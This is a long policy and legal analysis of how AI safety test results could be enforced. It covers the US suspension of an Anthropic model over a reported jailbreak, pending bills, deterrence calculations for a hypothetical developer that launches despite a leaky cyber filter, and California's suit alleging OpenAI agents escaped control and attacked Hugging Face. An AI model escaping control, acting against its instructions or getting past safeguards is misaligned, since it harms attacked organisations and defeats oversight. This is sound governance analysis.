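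Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report.

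The two accounts differ mainly on how serious the jailbreak was. Neither side disputes that officials asked for a withdrawal and that Anthropic kept the model online until the order came. Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic on the severity. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response was out of proportion to the findings. Gold's *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, found "no unique capabilities that justify a reaction close to this". The government may have had unpublished evidence, but its letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ legal basis for ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models*. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models.

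Anthropic's main defence was that other companies' models could do the same thing, but this argument did not prevent the order in June. Fennmark's management would make a similar argument about its rival.

#### How access returned

On 26 June, the Department of Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations. Four days later, it lifted the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company says that researchers at the Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the order rested on a view of the old safeguards that the government's own testers did not share.

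Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). In return, the company promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

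#### A licence without a standard

The order's legal basis is doubtful. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Department had treated remote access to software as not being an export. The regulation the Department cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, while the order covered all foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order, that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, but finds that existing rules on software weigh against it. No court settled the question. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, as its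 lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Critics objected even more strongly to the absence of a standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government had in effect created an arbitrary licensing regime that applies after release and has no agreed threshold for danger. Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would now have to go through the administration. OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

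Four House members from both parties asked the Department which criteria and evidence it had used, whether it had judged other companies' models the same way, and what would get the order lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over a separate dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked that dispute to the order, but the administration denied any connection.

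The government showed that it can stop a model within hours. If an official had taken a call from a Fennmark engineer on day eight as seriously as the one from Amazon, a similar letter could have arrived that afternoon. But Fennmark could not have known in advance which score would lead to a letter, or whether finishing the filter would prevent one. The order also formally covered only foreigners, so a developer that could verify nationality could have complied and kept selling the same model to Americans.

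### Federal agencies as users

The White House can impose stricter rules on the government's own use of AI without new legislation. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21. Its main safeguards apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, keep human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

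An agency's own Chief AI Officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after determining in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. This is better than a silent override because the officer has to sign a reason and send it outside the agency. But the memorandum does not require OMB's consent, and the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system.

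Each agency publishes its own summaries of these waivers, as far as law and government policy allow, and the memorandum does not require OMB to publish a combined count. The summaries need not include test results, so a reader may learn that an agency waived a test without learning how the system performs.

The memorandum governs only agencies' use of AI, and it exempts national security systems. If a benefits agency bought Fennmark's model to help decide claims, it would have to test how accurately and fairly the model handled them. If the agency then stopped using the model, Fennmark could still sell it to everyone else.

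### What bills in Congress would make binding

The main federal proposals differ in who could stop a release and on what grounds. The table draws on Legisletter's *S. 2938* and Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) for the first proposal, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) for the second, DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) for the third, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) for the last.

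| Proposal | What it would make binding | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy; at least $1 million a day for failing to comply | Referred to committee on 29 September 2025; the senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026 |
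| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models; overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Building in the means to slow, suspend or shut down a model when the federal cybersecurity agency orders it | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk tests, public reports, regular outside evaluation, and court orders against the gravest near-term risks | A private draft, shared with members of Congress by November 2026 |

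The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it takes part in the programme and supplies the information the Department requests. This is not quite a licence, because the developer does not have to pass the evaluation. Fennmark could hand over its logs, let officials confirm the six successes in ten, and still launch. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), the bill gives the Department no direct regulatory oversight, but the reporting duty and its penalties will probably grow into regulation. The bill would fill the gap in detection and require the Department to recommend a system of oversight to Congress, which could then add consequences for a bad result.

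Anthropic's draft would let the Department of Commerce block a release, but the legal standard is high. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could foreseeably, and soon, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours, so one who learned Fennmark's score on day seven might not report it until day ten. The department would then have to show that a model that breaks into one well-defended network could soon do over $1 billion in damage.

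Other proposals focus on audits. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. They also asked that the government set binding safety standards rather than companies. The second request matters more in Fennmark's case, because a federal standard would still apply on day ten even if the board had raised the company's own threshold.

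None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills in the Senate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers "self-policing".

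### Objections to licensing

Licensing delays useful products along with dangerous ones. While Fable was offline, network defenders could not use it either, and dozens of security researchers and executives complained in an open letter. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, warned in The Free Press that such moves could cripple AI progress. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could release almost nothing.

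Anthropic's point is a good reason to reject that standard, but a licensing authority could choose a better one. It could also limit delay by exempting low-risk models and approving planned updates in advance, as the FDA does, or by letting vetted customers use a model first, as the Department of Commerce did with Mythos. Fennmark's engineers need two months to finish the safeguards anyway, so a review that ran alongside their work would add little delay.

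Capture is harder to prevent. Regulators who need a company's engineers and computing power to test its models may come to see risks as the company does. After the June dispute, Anthropic offered the government both engineers and computing power. Large developers may also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Anthropic's draft would avoid part of that problem by covering only the largest companies, but a regulated company would still be writing its own regulator's powers. Restricting evaluators' business ties and publishing the reasons for each decision would help. Letting Fennmark's chief executive approve the launch, however, already gives the company all the control it could gain by capturing a regulator.

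The June order is the strongest evidence that officials might use a licensing power arbitrarily. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law quoted by Gold, accepts that national security requires discretion but criticises the lack of "any meaningful process". Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Days before the order, Amodei called for such a power with safeguards against political favouritism.

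Such a process can be quick in an emergency. With a published threshold and a rule like the one for dangerous medical devices, an official could stop Fennmark's launch on day eight and would have to give the company a hearing by day eighteen. If the engineers then proved that the model was safe, Fennmark would have lost about eight days of sales.

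## Fines and lawsuits after the fact

If no official acts on day eight and Fennmark launches with the leaky filter, others can only make the company pay afterward, through a regulator's fine, a state's lawsuit, or claims from people whose networks the model has helped to attack. Because payment comes after the launch, it can influence the decision only if management expects on day ten that the company will have to pay.

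### When disregarding a result pays

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker modelled an offender as someone who weighs the expected benefit of an offence against its expected cost. For a company that looks only at its average financial outcome, disregarding a test result pays when

*G* > *p* × *S*.

*G* is the company's gain from releasing the model now instead of complying with the rule. For Fennmark, that is the $40 million a two-month wait would cost. *p* is the probability that the company will be sanctioned, and *S* is the size of the sanction in dollars.

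Fennmark pays only if an authority learns about the disregarded result, takes action and wins. Suppose that the authority has a 50 per cent chance of learning about the result, a 50 per cent chance of then taking action, and an 80 per cent chance of winning. Then *p* is 0.2, and the maximum European fine for Fennmark, $60 million, has an expected cost of $12 million. At that probability, a sanction would have to exceed $200 million to make the launch unprofitable. California's $1 million penalty for a single violation would not make the launch unprofitable even if it were certain.

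The same penalties are even smaller relative to a larger company's revenue. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, or about $76,000 a minute. The figures below illustrate scale and do not predict the outcome of any real case.

| Sanction | Amount | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue | Expected cost at a 50 per cent chance of sanction |
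|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty at SB 53's maximum | $1 million | About 13 minutes | About 6.5 minutes |
| Fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover | $1.2 billion | About 11 days | About 5.5 days |

A fine's share of revenue differs from its share of profit, and the European Union's AI Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which is lower than current turnover for a fast-growing company. Deterrence depends on how the fine compares with *G*. A fine worth 11 days of revenue might deter a launch that gains the company a week's lead over its rivals, but probably not one that gains it a year's.

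The model leaves out the delay before a fine is paid. If Fennmark expects to pay the full $60 million in four years and discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the fine costs it about $41 million today. Even if the maximum fine were certain, it would barely exceed the gain from launching.

The formula also leaves out injunctions, which reduce *G* by taking the product off sale, and damage to reputation, which can occur even if no court finds a breach. Both can make a launch less attractive than the formula implies. The company pays *S*, but the chief executive makes the decision, may earn a bonus from the launch and may have left by the time of the judgment. Personal liability could therefore deter an executive even if the penalty were too small to matter to the company.

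### What general law can reach

The way AI statutes define their scope leaves gaps. The framework SB 53 requires covers only catastrophic risk, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act may not apply to a model still in testing. Older laws on trade practices, negligence and nuisance apply to all kinds of businesses, so a claimant doesn't have to show that a model passed a computing threshold or that an attack caused a billion dollars in damage.

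| Claim | Roughly what the claimant must show | How it might apply to Fennmark |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive practice | The company misled people or treated them unfairly | It told customers that it blocked attack requests |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care, and this caused harm | It launched with a filter that it knew was leaky |
| Strict product liability | A defective design or missing warning caused harm, even if the company was careful | It sold advanced security features without an identity check |
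| Negligent undertaking | It took on the task of protecting others and did so carelessly | It promised two safeguards, and others relied on them |
| Public nuisance | It unreasonably interfered with the safety of a large number of people | It exposed many networks to attack |

Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a private complaint filed in San Francisco, combines all of these claims except public nuisance. Negligent undertaking is particularly relevant to safety frameworks because it can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A company ordinarily has no duty to protect strangers from criminals, but it can become liable if it takes on that task and its carelessness increases the danger, or if people rely on its protection.

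Unlike a penalty under SB 53, a claim for damages requires the claimant to show that the company's conduct caused the harm. Fennmark would blame the customer who ordered the attack and argue that the customer could have used the rival's model instead. That argument is open to dispute as a reason for launching, but it might succeed as a defence against paying a particular victim.

### California's suit against OpenAI

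On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under general law in San Francisco Superior Court over its testing of AI agents. The complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, names two OpenAI companies and up to 100 defendants whom the state may identify later, but no executives.

The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, yet removed safeguards while training and testing them. The state also claims that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face. The allegation closest to Fennmark's case is that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing "even in the face of evidence that its cybersecurity safeguards were insufficient". If the state proves this, it will show that a company disregarded evidence about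 its own safeguards, though during testing rather than at a release.

It matters whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, because managers who understand a warning and carry on have made a decision much like an override, while staff who miss one may be careless. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but has yet to prove them.

#### The legal grounds

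California's first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the state says the damage from unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and people online could outweigh the testing's value to society.

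The state brings its two claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, not SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only those two laws. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case because it doesn't authorise a court to change how a developer tests its models. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, since breaching another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

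#### What the state wants

California is asking for injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and *disgorgement*, which would make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The size of those penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation, as two hypothetical counts show. If the court counted 80 of the losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state as one violation each by both named companies, there would be 160 violations. At $2,500 each, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue at the rate used above. If the court instead found that one company had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion.

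Disgorgement takes away a company's gain, but that is not enough to deter a launch if the company may escape sanction. Let *G* be the gain, *p* the chance of sanction, and *F* the penalty the company pays on top of returning the gain. Launching is still profitable on average when *G* > *p*(*G* + *F*). With a 20 per cent chance of sanction and a gain of $40 million, *F* would have to exceed $160 million to deter the launch. An injunction doesn't depend on this calculation in the same way, because it limits what OpenAI may do next.

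#### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He added that the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

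The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI against a claim of unfairness, because a court may consider what careful companies in the same field do. It helps little against the claim of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own testing.

California and OpenAI also disagree about how much the company has disclosed. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state had still not received answers to its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A subpoena gives an attorney general more power than a researcher or journalist has, but a company can still slow the investigation.

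As of 17 November 2026, no court had ruled on either claim. California filed the case about four months after the attack, which is quick for this kind of lawsuit but twelve times as long as Fennmark's launch schedule.

The suit may nevertheless raise the value of *p* that other developers use. The Los Angeles Times reports that the AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Whatever the court decides, the suit makes it harder for a company to assume that no attorney general would sue a business so valuable to the state.

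Other states tried persuasion. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a letter in which a coalition of attorneys general called on OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The demand would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence does, but OpenAI could refuse without violating any order.

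### Florida's suit and the federal inquiry

Florida had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT as a product for the public on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI sold the chatbot as safe while knowing it was dangerous, and that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and helped mass shooters. When several other states brought similar suits, OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

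The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts in the complaint: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, one for fraudulent misrepresentation, and one for public nuisance. The product liability counts depend on a court accepting that a chatbot is a product. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls this an unusual approach that could set a precedent.

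Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and disgorgement, according to PPC Land (2026). At the maximum, 100,000 violations would cost $1 billion, or about nine days of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has spoken of penalties in the billions.

Unlike California, Florida also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. It alleges that he directed the design, safety policies and deployment of ChatGPT and personally chose which features went into production. If a court agreed, the sanction would fall closer to the person who makes the release decision. It would influence future decisions less if the company or its insurer paid the judgment for him.

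Florida has also requested a *preliminary injunction*, an order that would restrain OpenAI before the trial. This is the quickest remedy that general law offers, but courts generally grant it only if the claimant is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. An attorney general who heard from a Fennmark engineer on day eight could request a similar order before the launch, but would have two days to persuade a judge that releasing the model would be unlawful.

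At the federal level, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, Reuters reported. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An inquiry is not a finding or an accusation. The FTC enforces a general federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. When a company first breaches that ban, the FTC usually obtains an order governing its future conduct, and it can seek civil penalties if the company then violates the order. The FTC might therefore have its main effect on a company like Fennmark when the company disregards a second evaluation result.

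### Test records as evidence of knowledge

A test result can change a negligence case because it changes what a careful company would have done. American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Omitting a precaution is careless if

*B* < *h* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *h* is the probability of harm that it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm.

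For Fennmark, *B* is the $40 million cost of waiting. Suppose an attack would cause $1 billion in damage. Before the test, management might have put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent, which gives an expected loss of $20 million and makes waiting look too expensive. After six successes in ten and a report that the filter leaks, 10 per cent might be more realistic, which raises the expected loss to $100 million and makes launching look careless. The test makes the 2 per cent estimate hard to defend, even though the model is no more dangerous than before.

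Proof of knowledge can also increase what the company pays. California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety. To get them from a company, a claimant must show that a senior person took part in the misconduct or approved it. A release log signed by the chief executive would be strong evidence of that.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), crash-test results helped victims win damages, but they had not stopped Ford from selling the car. Ford had crash-tested prototypes of its Pinto and found that the fuel tank leaked when the car was struck from behind at about 21 miles an hour. A former Ford engineer testified that top management went ahead with production knowing about the danger and the cheap ways to reduce it. After a fire in 1972 killed one person and severely burned another, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut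 to $3.5 million. California's Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award nine years after the fire.

Claimants are now making similar arguments about AI. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes private suits alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. To prove this, the claimants need the warnings and evidence that the people approving the release had read them. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted that, before the Hugging Face attack, it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That admission establishes a monitoring gap, but it doesn't show that senior managers knew of the researchers' view and rejected it.

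Records can also help a defendant. If Fennmark had waited, repaired the filter and tested it again, the same log would be its best evidence of reasonable care in a later lawsuit.

### When a safety promise becomes a deceptive statement

A company that publishes a safety framework but doesn't follow it may be deceiving customers and the public. California makes this argument against OpenAI, claiming that the company told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments while failing to follow its own policies.

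A deception claim is easier to prove when the promise is specific. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a company can defend as a general aspiration. Fennmark's clause is harder to defend that way because it gives a number and names two safeguards. A company can also face a deception claim over what it leaves out. Florida relies on advertisements that, it says, presented ChatGPT as reliable without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

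Deception law could also limit the board's change of threshold on day nine. Under SB 53, the company could leave version 4 on its website until day 39. Until then, customers would be reading a promise that Fennmark had already decided not to keep. The attorney general could argue that this misled them, whichever version was in force internally. Fennmark would answer that it published the change within the time the legislature allowed. That is a reasonable defence of the delay, but a weaker defence of continuing to advertise safeguards it had not finished. Announcing the change prominently before the launch would remove most of the deception claim, but not a negligence claim.

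### Does liability discourage testing?

A cautious lawyer may prefer that a company not run evaluations if a bad result could be used as evidence against it. In the California case, Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports, including research published in November that found more capable models harder to supervise. The figure of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. The state would have had less evidence to cite against a developer that had done less research and kept no count of incidents.

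Invented figures show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose that Fennmark has not yet tested its model and estimates a 50 per cent chance that it exceeds the threshold. The test costs $1 million. If the model exceeds the threshold and Fennmark launches it, the expected sanction is $100 million if the company knew and $10 million if it did not. Waiting still costs $40 million.

If Fennmark tests the model and finds it dangerous, waiting costs less than launching. The expected cost of testing is therefore $1 million + 0.5 × $40 million = $21 million, while the expected cost of launching without a test is 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million. A company that looked only at these costs would not test.

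Even if test results can be used against them in court, developers still need tests to improve their products and persuade customers to buy them, and good results help their defense. A frontier developer would also find it hard to claim ignorance. California points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so the state can argue, without relying on any particular test, that the company knew of the danger. But a developer can still avoid the tests most likely to produce incriminating results while running many others, and the proposed remedies are meant to make that choice unprofitable.

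#### A duty to test

A legislature can require the test and penalise a company that skips it, as Article 55 does in Europe. In the example, the expected penalty for skipping the test would have to exceed $16 million, the difference between $21 million and $5 million. If a regulator noticed a missing test 80 per cent of the time, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough. That is far less than the $200 million fine needed to deter Fennmark from disregarding a result, because a regulator can detect a missing report by asking for it.

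The duty works only if it requires an adequate test, since Fennmark could otherwise comply by running an easy one. Someone outside the company would need to define an adequate test, or at least check the one Fennmark chose.

#### Penalties for not looking

Courts can also weaken a company's incentive to remain ignorant of risks. Under the American doctrine of *wilful blindness*, a court can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have discovered, and California's rules on product warnings cover knowable risks as well as known ones.

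If Fennmark expected a court to treat its deliberate ignorance as knowledge, the cost of launching without a test would rise from $5 million to $50 million (0.5 × $100 million), and testing would be cheaper. But deliberate ignorance is hard to prove. A claimant has to distinguish a company that avoided a test to stay ignorant from one that sincerely thought the test was poor, and the decision not to run it may have left no record.

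#### Safe harbours

A *safe harbour* protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. The early version of California's SB 813 contained one for developers with certified models. The 2000 audit policy of the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a more established example. A company can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of a violation if it finds the violation through its own systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The EPA can still take away the company's economic gain from breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious actual harm.

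The requirement to correct the problem is essential because a law that rewarded testing alone could leave a developer willing to launch a model it knows is dangerous. Suppose a law did this by cutting most of the sanction for a knowing launch, leaving $5 million. Fennmark would test, because its expected cost would be $1 million + 0.5 × $5 million = $3.5 million, less than the $5 million it expects to pay without a test. It would then launch the dangerous model anyway, because the $5 million sanction is less than the $40 million cost of waiting.

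Keeping test results out of court would create a similar problem. Companies might test more freely, but a victim could no longer use the log to prove that the chief executive knew. Under a safe harbour modelled on the EPA's policy, Fennmark could earn protection by reporting the six successes and delaying the launch until both safeguards worked, but would lose it if it launched on day ten.

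## What connecting a result to enforcement requires

For a result of six successes in ten to stop Fennmark's launch, a legislature would have to define a trigger and ensure that the model on sale is the one tested. It would also have to choose an evaluator and an authority, and provide for an interim stop, a review, a sanction and later monitoring. Engineers have built or proposed tools to help with parts of this, but no tool can settle how much weight a test result deserves.

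### The trigger

The statute could adopt Fennmark's threshold of three successes in ten and the stricter decision rules described earlier, such as fixing the number of attempts and not setting a new threshold for a model already tested. The board could then no longer repeal them.

The cyber result has to count on its own. Suppose the law used a scorecard instead, with five topics worth 20 points each and a pass mark of 75. Fennmark's model could score zero on cyber, earn full marks on everything else and pass with 80. Lavi (2026) proves in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* that a weighted total can't guarantee any single condition if good marks elsewhere can make up for a failure. The proof covers decisions that AI systems make, such as suspending a user's account. Lavi would let a decision proceed only if every required condition holds. A failure leads to a delay, a referral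 or a request for more information, which suits test results because they can be wrong.

### The tested model and the model on sale

Fennmark could pass the test with one filter and sell the model with another. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes a check for such swaps. The developer lists every component of the product, including the model, its standing instructions, its tools, the documents it can search and the supporting software, and computes a hash for each. A checker then hashes what is running, and any mismatch fails the check, even if the product's answers look the same. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) would add the settings and filters that shape each answer, along with a time stamp.

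If every mismatch voided the result, Fennmark would have to repeat its cyber test whenever someone added a document. A workable rule would sort changes by how they could affect the score. New weights, new tools or a different filter would void the result immediately. New standing instructions would require a short retest, and a routine security patch would require only a log entry. The evaluator should classify each change, since Fennmark has an incentive to label a new filter a patch to keep its result valid.

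Results also go stale when nothing in the product changes, because users and attackers learn. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with a confidence that decays exponentially:

Conf(*t*) = Conf₀ × e^(−λ*t*).

If a test gives 95 per cent confidence, the law requires 90 per cent and confidence decays at a rate λ of 1 per cent a month, the result stays valid for ln(0.95/0.90)/0.01, or about 5.4 months. At 5 per cent a month, it stays valid for about one month. Srivastava and Sah stress that the formula is only a sketch and that real evidence often loses its value in sudden drops. A law would therefore need both an expiry date and a list of events that end a result's validity early.

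### The evaluator and the authority

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) favours outside evaluators because insiders have a conflict of interest, but it notes that outsiders may lack critical information. The law would have to give evaluators a right of access, since the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on an invitation. The authority could also assign the evaluator and collect the fee, which would stop Fennmark from shopping for a lenient evaluator.

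Few qualified AI auditors are available to assign. Kim and colleagues describe training and accreditation for AI auditors as being at an early stage. They interviewed six experts and tried their own method on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, neither of which resembles a model that attacks networks.

Srivastava and Sah separate the people who produce evidence, those who verify it and those who set the threshold and decide. At Fennmark, the engineers would produce the logs, the outside evaluator would verify them and a public authority would decide. The statute should name one office and require the evaluator to send the result to that office and the company at the same time. The office would then learn of the six successes from the evaluator instead of from a whistleblower on day eight.

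### Why a test result should not execute itself

Suppose 100 models are ready for release and ten are over the risk line. A test catches 80 per cent of those ten and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 90. It therefore flags 17 models, eight correctly and nine wrongly, and misses two dangerous ones. Only 47 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous, so a law that banned every flagged model would be wrong slightly more often than right. This share falls when dangerous models are rarer. If only one model in 100 were over the line, the same test would flag about eleven, and on average fewer than one of them would be dangerous.

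Ignoring the flags would put all ten dangerous models on sale. A provisional stop avoids both mistakes but causes a delay. Suppose the authority holds back all 17 models and gives each a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. On average, 6.4 of the 8 dangerous models fail again, as do 0.9 of the 9 harmless ones. About 88 per cent of the models that fail twice are dangerous, so failing twice is a much better basis for a lasting ban. But an average of 1.6 dangerous models that failed the first test pass the second.

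Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous model does. Assume that a harmless model is worth $400 million to society, a month's delay for the review costs $20 million, and dangerous models have no value. The table shows the total cost of each response to the 17 flags at two invented levels of harm per dangerous model.

| Response | Harm of $1 billion each | Harm of $10 billion each |
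|---|---|---|
| Release all 17 | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| Ban all 17 for good | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Stop, retest, and release those that pass | About $2.1 billion | About $16.5 billion |

With the smaller harm, stopping and retesting is cheapest. With the larger harm, the 1.6 dangerous models that pass the review cost far more than losing the nine harmless products a ban would block. On these figures, the two policies cost the same when a dangerous model does about $1.9 billion of damage.

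This is the case for a stricter rule where harm is irreversible. A developer can release a delayed model later but can't take back published weights. The stop also doesn't have to be permanent. If the developer can get it lifted by adding safeguards and proving that they work, the nine harmless models lose only some months of sales, which makes the strict rule cheaper. If the potential harm is large enough, the same reasoning applies to models that passed the first test. Two of those 83 are dangerous, so if each dangerous model would cause more than about $16 billion of harm, even passing this test wouldn't justify a release, and the authority would need a better test.

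The weakest assumption is that the second evaluator is independent of the first. If it used the same simulated networks, it would repeat the same mistakes, so the reviewers should test the disputed ability in a different way.

### The stop, the appeal and what follows

An interim stop needs a time limit, and the law has to specify what happens when it expires. If the stop lapses automatically, a dangerous model could be released because the agency was slow, but if it continues, the agency can ban a model by doing nothing. The calculation above suggests that the rule should depend on whether the developer can switch the model off. For a product that the developer can switch off, the stop could lapse after 30 days unless the agency publishes findings that confirm the result. For downloadable weights, it would continue until the developer showed that the model was safe enough.

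Fennmark wants to launch through its API, so the 30-day rule would apply. The model would stay off the market during the review, when Fennmark's engineers could argue that the simulated networks were too easy. An appeal should go to people who did not impose the stop, and they should be able to examine the test as well as the procedure. The evaluator also needs a right to appeal when the authority lifts a stop, because otherwise only companies could appeal, and they would argue for release.

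The sanction has to deter Fennmark from launching during the stop or giving the evaluator a different model. At the earlier one-in-five chance of punishment, the sanction had to exceed $200 million to outweigh the $40 million gain. If the authority already has the result and can check which model is running, that chance might rise to 95 per cent, and a sanction just over $42 million would be enough.

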